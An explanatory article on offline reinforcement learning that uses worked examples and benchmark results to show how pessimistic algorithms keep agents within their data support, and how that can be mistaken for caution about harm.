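# Conservatism in offline reinforcement learning mistaken for caution about harm

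## Offline learning, pessimism and two reasons an agent may look cautious

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that makes decisions, on a fixed set of recorded decisions, without letting it try anything for itself while it learns. Most current methods are pessimistic, or conservative, meaning that they give a low value to any action about which the records contain little. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reported that agents trained this way can behave safely even when the rewards in their data are zero, random or reversed. A simulated robot that stays on its feet after such training looks as though it is avoiding harm, but nothing in the training marked falling as harmful. Much of the explanation is that a conservative agent avoids actions that are poorly covered in its data, whether or not they are harmful.

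### From trial and error to recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a task is a series of steps. At each step the agent (the program making the decisions) observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state. The state might be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives an example in which the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The aim is to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over the whole task, which often differs from collecting the most reward at the next step.

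The usual measure of reward over a whole task is the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew the true values under the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state, but in practice it has to estimate those values.

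In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, which is fine in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as settings where trial and error is a problem, because patients, users and students are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and the learner's poor early decisions would affect real people. Offline learning instead uses existing logs of the system's normal operation.

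The dataset is a list of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A run of consecutive steps is a trajectory. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, which may be a physician, a hand-written controller, an older agent or a mixture of these. Theorists assume that the recorded state-action pairs come from some distribution μ, and they call the set of pairs with positive probability under μ the data support. The learner has only counts from the dataset and no direct access to μ, so in practice a pair that appears once in a million records is almost the same as one that never appears.

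The dataset also includes the reward labels, which can be wrong. This section uses "data reward" for the label the agent trains on and "true reward" for the reward by which people judge the result.

The simplest way to use such a dataset is behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards. It fits a model to predict the recorded action from the state, like any classifier, and then acts on the predictions. It should do roughly as well as the behaviour policy. To do better, the agent has to use the rewards, which causes problems when the data are fixed.

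### Why untried actions look good

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating values. For each recorded step, it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state, and then moves its estimate for the recorded action towards that target. The problem is that the maximum includes actions that nobody took in that next state, and their estimates are whatever the neural network (or the random starting value) happens to produce.

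Suppose the recorded action in the next state is worth 5, and an untried action is worth 2 but is estimated at 9. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but Q-learning computes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The error then carries into the target for the previous step, and so on back along the trajectory. The overestimation is more or less systematic, because taking a maximum over many noisy estimates tends to select the action with the largest upward error.

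An online agent would soon take the overrated action, receive a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't correct its estimate of 9 this way, because only trying the action would show that the estimate is too high, and the agent can't run any more trials.

Overestimating the value of actions can greatly reduce what an agent earns. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a retailer with 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods in which to sell them and ten possible prices. Each unit left unsold at the end cost $2. The methods learned from records of a pricing rule that charged more when demand was high, with some random variation. Fitted Q-iteration, which has no protection against overestimation, earned 24.7 per cent of what the best possible policy earns, while three pessimistic methods earned about 92 per cent.

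Behaviour cloning earned 96.8 per cent. The recorded pricing was evidently close to optimal, so there was little to gain by departing from it. A single simulated problem is little evidence about which method is best in general, but it shows how badly the unprotected version can go wrong even when a sensible policy produced the data.

### A lower bound in place of an average

The same failure appears in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the best action, A, always gives a reward of 0.5 and a worse one, B, gives either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.25. If the behaviour policy tried A a hundred times and B once, there is a one-in-four chance that the single trial of B gave 1. In that case B has the higher recorded average, and a naive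 learner picks it.

The remedy is to compare lower confidence bounds instead of averages. From each action's average, subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows:

b(a) = √( ln(2|A| / δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the data, |A| is the number of actions (two here), and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 80 ≈ 4.38, which gives the following results.

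| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.148 | 0.352 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.480 | −0.480 |

The agent now picks A, which is correct. It could still pick B with more evidence, since six trials that all gave a reward of 1 would raise B's bound to about 0.396. Given B's true odds, the chance of that is one in 4,096.

More data of the same lopsided kind would not have helped the naive learner. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) works through a version with normally distributed noise in which every record but one is of the better action. Picking the action with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation however large the dataset grows, because the single trial of the worse action remains just as noisy. The lower-bound rule's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over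 the square root of the number of records, provided that the best action keeps a fixed share of them. Much of the rule's appeal is that it needs good coverage of only one good action.

The penalty depends on how often somebody has tried the action, the number of actions and δ. Harm does not enter the calculation, so it would be the same if B were a new flavour of ice cream or an untested drug. The penalty keeps the agent from choosing an action because of a lucky average. In online learning, a standard method called the upper confidence bound adds a very similar term instead of subtracting it, to encourage exploration. Adding the penalties in the table would give A 0.648 and B 2.480, and the agent would choose B, the action it knew least about, even though B would be no more or less dangerous than before.

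Rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1, but the two penalties in the table differ by 1.33, so no reward labels could make the agent choose B. Even if every trial of A were labelled 0 and the trial of B were labelled 1, A would still score higher, at −0.148 against −0.480. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that, for bandits in general, the rule becomes "pick whatever the data contain most often" as the weight on the penalty grows, and "pick the highest average" as the weight falls to zero. A pessimistic learner is therefore somewhere between imitation and reward-seeking, and it can be very close to imitation when data on the alternatives are thin enough.

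In tasks with many steps, the penalty enters the target at every step, so it spreads backwards along trajectories just as the overestimates did. An action with many records can still get a low value if it leads to states with few or none.

Counting trials works only when the states are few enough to recur. For larger problems researchers have developed several substitutes, which fall roughly into these groups:

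- Some methods penalise the values directly. Conservative Q-Learning, for instance, pushes down the estimated values of all actions during training and pushes those of the recorded actions back up.
- Others keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, either with a penalty for straying or, as in Batch-Constrained Q-Learning, by ruling out any action that the behaviour policy was unlikely to take.
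- A third group learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, and lowers the reward wherever that model is uncertain.

These methods differ a good deal in their mathematics and in how strongly they hold the agent to its data, but they all discourage actions because the data lacks records of them.

### Three robots that avoid a staircase

After training, a delivery robot in an office building with an open staircase might keep well away from the stairs for at least three quite different reasons.

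One reason the agent may look cautious is that someone penalised the harm. In that case, the records include some falls, each with a large negative reward or a separate cost label, and the agent has learned to avoid what causes them.

The harm may instead lower the robot's return. Again the records include falls, but nobody labelled them as bad. The reward counts parcels delivered, and a robot that has fallen down the stairs delivers no more, so policies that go near the edge score worse. The robot avoids falls, as it avoids slow lifts, because they reduce the number of parcels it delivers.

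In the last case, the records contain no falls. A supervisor with a remote control stopped every robot before it reached the top step, so the data don't cover what happens beyond it. A pessimistic agent assigns a low value to going there because of this gap in the data.

An observer in the corridor could not tell these robots apart. The distinction matters for interpreting the experiments of Li and colleagues, who gave standard offline algorithms no safety signal and contrast them with constrained methods, which learn from explicit labels of each violation. Because the standard algorithms had no such labels, the first explanation cannot account for their results under wrong rewards. Either of the other two could still apply, and deciding between them requires checking what the reward measured and what the data contained.

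### Defining the two kinds of caution

A counterfactual test can separate the two reasons more sharply than any description of the behaviour can. The test is to change what is harmful while keeping the data support fixed, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Changing which actions do damage does not affect support-based caution, because the agent avoids an action when the data do not cover it or what follows it, regardless of what the action would do to anyone. Under harm-based caution, the agent avoids an action because of a signal that it does damage, so if a different action becomes the damaging one, the signal changes and the agent avoids that action instead.

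The comparison is fair only if the new harm lies inside the data support, since a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid anything outside it anyway. Any damage labels in the dataset must also be moved to the new location, because an agent cannot respond to damage that the data does not record.

In the two-action example, suppose that A, the well-tried action, injures a bystander every time. If nobody records injuries, the table stays the same and the agent keeps choosing A. Suppose instead that the record-keeper marks the injuries by entering a reward of 0 for each trial of A. As the arithmetic above showed, the agent still chooses A, because B has been tried only once and the agent's caution about sparse data outweighs the evidence of harm.

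With a hundred trials of each action, the result is different. If the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the lower bounds are 0.352 and 0.102, and the agent picks A. If we label the injuries with zeros, A's bound falls to −0.148 and the same algorithm picks B. The kind of caution an agent shows therefore depends on the algorithm, the coverage of the data and the labels together, and cannot be inferred from the method's name.

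The robot that avoids the stairs only because a fall ends its deliveries fits neither definition. Its data include falls, so a gap in the data does not explain its avoidance. But it would keep brushing past people in a narrow corridor, despite the harm, if doing so did not reduce its deliveries. The robot responds to lost reward, which happens to coincide with damage on the stairs. This may well be the most common source of apparent caution in practice, and it is easy to mistake for caution about harm.

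The phrase "survival instinct" can lead to a different mistake. In discussions of AI risk, talk of an agent's survival usually means that it resists being switched off. Li and colleagues use the term for an incentive to stay within the data support over the long term, which keeps the agent's trajectory close to the recorded ones. In a walking task the two kinds of behavior can look alike, since staying close to the recordings may keep the robot upright and running for longer. But if every recording showed the delivery robot powering down at the end of its shift and staying off until morning, a policy that stays within the data would do the same.

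## What agents did when trained on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to see how much offline reinforcement learning depends on its reward labels. They kept the recorded states and actions, replaced the rewards, and scored the resulting agents by the true reward. On some datasets the replacement made almost no difference, and occasionally it helped. On others the agents did worse than they would have by copying the data.

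### Thirty datasets and five algorithms

Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for testing offline methods. They show three simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as they can: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah, a flat running animal with a front leg and a back leg. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Hopper and walker2d episodes end early if the robot falls, but halfcheetah episodes always run to the end.

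Each robot has five datasets, named after the policies that produced them. The random set comes from an untrained policy, the expert set from a fully trained one, and the medium set from one whose training stopped partway. Medium-expert combines the medium and expert sets. Medium-replay contains the data recorded while an agent trained to medium level, so it comes from many policies.

The other fifteen datasets come from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a peg into a hole. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts, ten by a hand-written controller and a hundred by the same controller with random noise added to its movements.

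They tested five algorithms:

- ATAC trains a policy against a critic, a second network that estimates values. Among the estimates that roughly fit the data, training pushes the critic towards those that make the policy look worst in comparison with the recorded actions.
- PSPI is similar, but its critic minimises the policy's estimated value outright, with no comparison to the recorded actions.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns values from recorded actions only. It then copies those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out well.
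- CQL is Conservative Q-Learning, which penalises the estimated values directly.
- Decision Transformer is a sequence model of the kind used for text. It predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and a target for the reward still to come, and it has no pessimism built in.

Every algorithm was trained on every dataset with four sets of reward labels: the true reward, zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. For each combination, ten agents were trained with different random seeds, and each was tested for 50 episodes. D4RL scores are always calculated from the true reward, whatever reward the agent trained on. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

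### What the reversed reward encourages

Some of the three wrong rewards are further from the true reward than others. The hopper's true reward at each step is 1 for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Labels of zero remove all of this. Random labels remove less, because they average 0.5 per step, so a hopper that stays up longer still collects more. It is therefore not very surprising that hoppers trained on random labels balance well.

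Reversing the sign of the reward is a much harder test. The hopper now loses 1 for every step it stays upright, and more for moving forward. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the discounted total of the upright term alone is −100 for a hopper that never falls and close to zero for one that falls immediately. An agent that only maximized this reward should therefore fall immediately, so if it stays upright, something other than the reward is responsible.

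Li and colleagues removed the falls from the hopper and walker2d data before training on wrong rewards, so these agents' training data contained no examples of a fall ending the losses.

### Hoppers that stay up

The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten agents. The "Data" column gives the average in the recordings, and "Cloning" means behaviour cloning. The Meta-World rows give the percentage of successful attempts.

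| Dataset and algorithm | Data | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC: score | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium, ATAC: steps | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| hopper-medium-replay, PSPI: score | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.4 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, PSPI: steps | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 1,000 |
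| halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC: score | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL: score | 62.0 | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL: steps | 840 | 895 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |
| peg-insert-side, ATAC: success | – | 58 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| drawer-open, ATAC: success | – | 88 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 69 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one, and roughly twice as well as the policy that collected the data. It also stayed upright for almost the whole episode, even when the reward labels penalised it for doing so. Li, Misra and colleagues add on the project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that the policies trained on different rewards look much like each other but different from the one that collected the data.

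The improvement comes almost entirely from staying upright longer. Dividing score by steps gives about 0.097 per step for the recordings and 0.094 for ATAC with zero reward, so the agent hopped no faster than the hopper in the data but kept going more than twice as long. Trained with the true reward, ATAC scored about 0.105 per step but fell after 808 steps on average, so its total was lower than with zero reward. The true reward is higher for faster hopping, which may well be less stable.

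The other algorithms were less consistent on the same data. PSPI scored between 88 and 93 with wrong rewards, much like ATAC. IQL scored between 53 and 63 whatever the labels, not far from cloning's score. CQL reached 89.0 with the reversed reward but only 36.9 with random labels.

ATAC's result extends beyond this dataset. On eight of the ten hopper and walker2d datasets, even its worst score with a wrong reward was higher than cloning's, although by only 0.1 points on hopper-expert. On the five halfcheetah datasets, its worst score was higher than cloning's only once, by 0.3 points.

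Li and colleagues also count the walker2d and halfcheetah expert datasets as successes, since all five algorithms reached expert level there with any reward labels. But cloning reached the same level, so staying close to the expert recordings explains most of the agents' performance.

### Upright but not hopping

On hopper-medium-replay, agents trained using PSPI with zero reward stayed up for all 1,000 steps, just as they did with the true reward, but they scored 32.4 instead of 101.4. This shows that an agent can stay up without doing the task well, which the hopper-medium results don't show.

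These hoppers were probably standing nearly still. A hopper that stands for a whole episode collects the upright bonus 1,000 times and nothing for speed. Its total of 1,000 converts to a score of about 31 using D4RL's reference returns. PSPI scored 31.0 with the reversed reward, and the ten agents' scores hardly differed.

ATAC did something similar on hopper-random. With the reversed reward it stayed up for 959 steps and scored 30.5, although the recorded hoppers fall after 22 steps on average. Part of the effect comes from removing the falls, which also raised ATAC's average with the true reward from 79 steps to 567. These agents balance well, but they would be useless for tasks that require a robot to go somewhere.

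Judged only by how often they fall, these agents would rate as highly as the ones trained on the true reward. So there is broader evidence that pessimistic agents stay upright when trained on wrong rewards than that they perform well, and the two claims shouldn't be confused.

### Where the labels mattered

On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 41.0 to 46.4 with the wrong ones, well below the average score in the data.

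The medium recordings in the dataset average 40.7 and the expert ones 88.1. The combined set averages 64.4, exactly halfway between them. An agent could therefore stay close to its data by running either slowly or fast. With the reversed reward, which favors running slowly, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4, all within three points of the medium recordings' average. These agents appear to have gone wrong by following the slow half of the data.

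The hopper results may not generalise to other datasets. The same algorithm that seemed to disregard a reversed reward on hopper-medium followed one on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the data included both slow and fast behaviour. Li and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d. An agent can stay within such varied data in many ways, so it needs a good reward to choose among them. They add that a more diverse dataset can hurt when good labels are unavailable, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible.

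CQL failed differently on walker2d-medium, where the robot usually lost its balance and fell within a few hundred steps. Its score dropped from 81.4 to between 1.2 and 14.5. The wrong labels may have contributed nothing to this failure, because CQL scored only 2.1 with the true reward once Li and colleagues had removed the falls from the data. The result does show that a pessimistic algorithm doesn't guarantee that the trained agent stays upright.

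### Robot arms

In the Meta-World tasks, the true reward is between −1 and 0 at every step and the episode ends when the arm succeeds, so the arm gets the highest total reward by finishing quickly. With the sign reversed, it gets up to 1 at every step until it succeeds or reaches the 500-step limit, so the best plan is never to finish. Random rewards have much the same effect, because they are also positive and add up the longer the arm goes without succeeding.

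In the peg-insert-side test, which used goals that were not in the training data, ATAC succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with the reversed reward, against 82 per cent with the true reward and 58 per cent for cloning. PSPI did about as well, with 91 per cent. But IQL dropped from 60 per cent with the true reward to 11 per cent with the reversed one. CQL and Decision Transformer hardly ever succeeded with any reward labels, including the true ones.

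The results were different on Drawer-open, where ATAC's success rate was 72 per cent with the true reward, 35 per cent with zero reward and 69 per cent with the reversed reward. Behaviour cloning succeeded more often, at 88 per cent. IQL's success rate fell steadily from 93 to 52 per cent as the reward labels got worse. Decision Transformer opened the drawer every time.

ATAC did much better with reversed labels than with zeros, which is odd. Its results on window-open were odder still: 51 per cent with the true reward, 74 with zeros and 100 with the reversed reward. Standard errors run up to 13 points, and training over long episodes is unstable, so I would not look for a deep reason. *Survival Instinct* mentions overfitting and optimisation errors as possible causes of ATAC's trouble on drawer-open, bin-picking and box-close.

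Two features of the design limit what the Meta-World results can show. Cloning often did better than offline learning with the true reward (on bin-picking, for instance, it reached 72 per cent against ATAC's 41), so it means little that wrong rewards did no harm on those tasks. Li and colleagues had also changed the tasks so that a successful attempt ends with a special flag in the data. They kept the flag when they replaced the rewards, so the data still marked which attempts had worked. In the original version, every recording would have had the same length, and Li and colleagues say that such data would not generally favour good policies.

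### How the true reward came back in

The experiment has a weakness that affects both the D4RL and Meta-World results. The choice of settings gave the wrong-reward agents some information about the true reward.

Every algorithm except Decision Transformer has one or two settings that control how pessimistic it is. In ATAC, for example, β weights how closely the critic must fit the data, and a lower β leaves more room for pessimism. Li and colleagues tried four values (0.1, 1, 10 and 100) separately for every dataset and set of labels. For each value, they trained two agents on D4RL or three on Meta-World, ran them in the simulator, and kept the value that performed best. On D4RL, they judged performance by the normalised score, which uses the true reward. They then trained ten new agents with the chosen value and reported those agents' results.

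Of the roughly 16,000 agents, 6,600 were trained only to tune settings on these two benchmarks. With the reversed reward, the best β for ATAC was 1 or lower on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with eight with the true reward. Counteracting the reversed labels seems to require the stronger pessimism of a low β. Li and colleagues could choose β this way because they could see the true scores, which someone with only the reversed labels could not.

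Training new agents for the final results was good practice, and it removes some of the luck from tuning. On hopper-medium-expert with random labels, PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning, but the ten new agents averaged 58.8. However, retraining doesn't remove the information that went into choosing the settings.

Picking one of four values can't teach an agent to hop, so the main finding probably holds. But the choice could determine whether an agent stays up or falls, and the tables give scores only for the chosen values. A cleaner test would fix the degree of pessimism in advance, or choose it using only the labels that the agent trains on. Until somebody runs that test, the scores are best read as what a pessimistic algorithm can achieve with wrong rewards when its pessimism is well set.

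### An earlier result with constant rewards

Others had noticed before Li and colleagues that rewards often matter little in these datasets. Shin, Dragan and Brown reported a similar result in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), and an earlier version of their work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), already contained the comparison. Li and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their own paper.

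Shin and colleagues wanted to learn a reward from people's preferences between pairs of recordings, and they needed test problems on which a better reward would lead to a better agent. To find such problems, they replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and checked the effect. They evaluated four algorithms and gave figures for one, Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds.

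On halfcheetah-medium, AWR earned a return of 4,096 with the true reward, 3,898 with zero rewards and 3,984 with the constant reward. On hopper-medium, the returns were 1,152, 964 and 1,193. Agents trained on fake rewards seemed to do nearly as well as those trained on real ones, or slightly better.

For AWR with zero rewards there is a simple explanation. The algorithm copies recorded actions, and it gives each one a weight of

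exp( (R − V(s)) / β )

where R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the usual return from that state, and β here controls how sharply the weights vary. If all rewards are zero, R and V(s) are both zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. AWR then becomes behaviour cloning exactly. Its zero-reward results therefore show how good the recordings are, and how little AWR gained from the true reward. They can't show an agent doing better than cloning, which is what makes the ATAC results on hopper-medium interesting.

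When recordings differ in length, a positive constant reward gives the longer ones higher returns, so the algorithm copies them more. On hopper-random, AWR earned 130 with the constant reward and 123 with the true reward, but 29 when every reward was zero. Shin and colleagues describe this as information leaking through the terminal states.

In their results, AWR earned only 468 on halfcheetah-expert with the true reward, far less than the 4,096 it earned from the medium data, so it evidently failed to learn from the expert recordings. The similar score with zero rewards (493) therefore shows little. The column headed "random" almost certainly shows the score of a random policy, because the value is the same for all five halfcheetah datasets, although Li and colleagues describe the earlier work as using random rewards.

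Shin and colleagues also found problems on which fake rewards failed. In maze2d-medium, AWR scored 134.6 with the true reward but only 34.5 when every reward was replaced with zero, which is below the 44.8 of a random policy. The recordings for this task show a ball travelling between random points, so copying them does not take the ball to any particular place.

They then built tasks in which the agent's behaviour would have to depend on the labels. In one, they recorded 1,000 runs of a cart with a pole attached, all under random control, and trained agents from preferences between short clips. With one set of preferences, the agent kept the pole balanced for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. With another, it swung the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. Both agents learned from the same recordings, so the difference in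 behaviour came from the labels, much as it did for the halfcheetah.

### Wrong rewards as a control

If an agent can score well without a meaningful reward, a good score is weak evidence that the reward is good. Li and colleagues therefore suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check. To measure how much a dataset helps, they propose dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst return under zero, random and reversed labels. Taking 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give 100 / 8.5 ≈ 11.8 for hopper-medium and 100 / 59 ≈ 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The tuning problem also affects this measure, since it uses the same scores.

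Researchers who learn rewards from preferences have taken up the idea. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that most earlier papers tested their methods on D4RL, where a completely wrong reward can still produce a good policy, and it argues for new datasets on which this does not happen. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets from that line of work because agents can't learn the tasks from them with random or constant rewards. Wrong rewards thus still produce good policies in some Meta-World experiments but not in others, which fits the view that the recordings matter more than the task.

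There is less evidence from outside the benchmarks, but some of it bears directly on safety. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tests PAINT, a method that adapts blood glucose control to a patient's preferences. To imitate labelling mistakes, the researchers reversed the preference in a growing share of the labels. Performance got significantly worse only when all the labels were wrong. They suggest that the pessimism of offline learning may explain this robustness, and they regard the result as good news for safety.

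I think this is only partly right. Protection against mistaken labels is useful if the recorded treatment was sound, and the paper notes that its goals probably resembled those of whoever produced the data. But if the method keeps to the recorded treatment when a patient's labels are wrong, it may also do so when the labels are right and the treatment doesn't suit that patient. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it only reversed correct labels.

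Reward labels did matter in one driving task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared several ways of labelling data for a car that must brake for partly hidden pedestrians. Simple labels were enough in easy scenes, but agents needed more meaningful labels to avoid collisions reliably in complicated ones.

### Insensitivity without pessimism

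An agent can also be insensitive to its reward for reasons unrelated to pessimism. In a common way of training language models on mathematics, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the answers that earn a reward, with no fixed dataset to stay close to. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment on "spurious rewards" in which researchers rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model, amplified the model's existing habit of code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. Another explanation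 is that the model had already seen the test, since it can reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 when given the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers. But memory of the test probably doesn't explain all the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent using random rewards and "questions" made of random tokens, provided that the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. The cause is still disputed, but all of these explanations depend on what the model could do before the training began, and none requires pessimism about missing data.

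Decision Transformer is a similar case from Li and colleagues' own experiment. It has no pessimism, yet it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on hopper-medium with all four sets of labels. They suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns. With zero reward, its target return is always zero, so it amounts to behavioural cloning with a memory of the last 20 steps. In that form it beat ordinary cloning by a wide margin on some datasets, scoring 53.9 against 19.3 on walker2d-medium-replay, for example.

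Ordinary cloning is therefore a rather weak baseline. On walker2d-medium with zero reward, ATAC scored 76.6, well above cloning's 68.1 but barely above Decision Transformer's 75.7, so pessimism need not explain much of the gain over cloning. On hopper-medium, also with zero reward, ATAC scored 94.0 and Decision Transformer 63.5. This gap of about thirty points most needs an explanation in terms of pessimism.

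## How pessimism becomes an implicit rule to stay within the data

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as though it were maximising the reward in the data under an extra rule never to leave the data support. They use this to explain why hoppers stayed upright despite reversed rewards. The rule follows from the low values that pessimism gives to whatever the data do not cover, and is not written into the algorithm or the dataset.

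### The constrained problem

A constrained decision problem (CMDP) has one long-run quantity to maximise and a second, the cost, to keep below a limit. In work on safety the cost usually counts some kind of damage, such as collisions. The problem that Li and colleagues derive has the same form but a different cost:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here V_r̃(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under the data reward r̃. V_c(π) is the expected discounted total of a cost c_μ, which has this value for each state-action pair:

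c_μ(s, a) = 1 if μ(s, a) = 0, and 0 otherwise

A step receives a penalty of 1 if it lies outside the data support and 0 if it lies inside. The penalty is never negative, so a policy's expected total penalty is zero only if the policy has no chance of taking an unsupported step.

The cost c_μ depends only on μ, so it is 0 for an action that injures someone if the data include that action, and 1 for a harmless action if they don't. The true reward r appears in neither the constraint nor the objective. Li and colleagues remark that the cost needn't be all-or-nothing, and that any cost would do if it is zero on the support and positive everywhere else. But any such cost is still zero for harmful actions in the support.

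The objective still includes the reward from the data, so that reward determines which of the policies satisfying the constraint the agent learns. This is consistent with the halfcheetah-medium-expert results, where agents trained on reversed labels ran slowly. If only a few policies stay within the data, the labels have little effect on what the agent learns.

### Two actions at the top of a staircase

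Suppose the delivery robot from the staircase example is in a corridor, state A, and has two actions. "Stay" keeps it in A, and the data contain many examples of this action. "Go" takes it to state B, the top step, where the supervisor always stopped the recording because of the hazard. The data therefore include the step from A to B but no action taken in B. The discount is 0.9, and every recorded step has the label −1.

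Staying forever is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. Going is worth −1 plus 0.9 times the value of B. The data contain nothing about what happens after B, so the algorithm has to supply a value for B, and the robot's choice depends on that value.

| Value given to B | Value of going | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19 | −10 | Stay |
| −10 | −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10 | −10 | Tie |
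| 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | −10 | Go |

The staircase is equally dangerous in all three rows. The robot avoids it only if the algorithm assigns unrecorded states a value below −10, the value of staying.

The figure of −20 comes from the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI. They did not let the target values in training fall below

V_min = 2 / (1 − γ) × min(−1, r̃_min)

where r̃_min is the lowest data reward. With a discount of 0.9 and labels of −1, this floor is −20, twice as bad as the worst return that the recorded steps could produce. It is only a lower limit. Training pushes the critic's estimates for poorly covered actions down towards it, and how far they fall depends on the strength of the pessimism.

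The formula gives −20 even when all the labels are zero. Staying is then worth 0 and going is worth −18, so the robot stays even though its rewards contain no information.

Neural networks don't automatically assign low values to unrecorded actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained value networks on several benchmark datasets and then looked for the action each network rated highest. On hopper-medium, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the robot's maximum action size, while the top-rated actions averaged 95%.

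The paper attributes this to the networks' tendency to extrapolate in a straight line, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising beyond it. Layer normalisation, a standard way of keeping a network's internal signals on a constant scale, barely helped and gave 0.94. Part of the paper's remedy is to train the network to give very low values to actions far outside the robot's physical limits, so that the estimates fall as actions move towards that region.

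That low value is the minimum reward divided by 1 − γ, multiplied by a reward scaling factor. Without the scaling, the formula would give −10 for the robot at the staircase, which is the tied row of the table. The method applies this value to impossible actions, not unrecorded states, so the tie does not count against it. But the tie shows that the 2 in Li and colleagues' formula matters, because a floor equal to the worst possible return would not have been low enough to keep this robot away from the stairs.

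### Why copying recorded actions is not enough

The step from A to B is in the data, so behaviour cloning reproduces it. If the behaviour policy chose "go" 5 per cent of the time in A, a perfect clone does the same, and it has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of reaching B within 20 steps. The data contain no action in B for it to copy. A rule that only forbids unrecorded actions would not keep the clone out of B, because "go" is a recorded action in A.

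The pessimistic robot avoids "go" because B has a low value. In a longer corridor, that low value would spread backwards and turn the robot away well before the last recorded step. Li and colleagues therefore describe the survival instinct as a long-term behaviour. Cloning generally matches it only under a stronger condition, such as when every recording is complete, with no interventions or time-outs.

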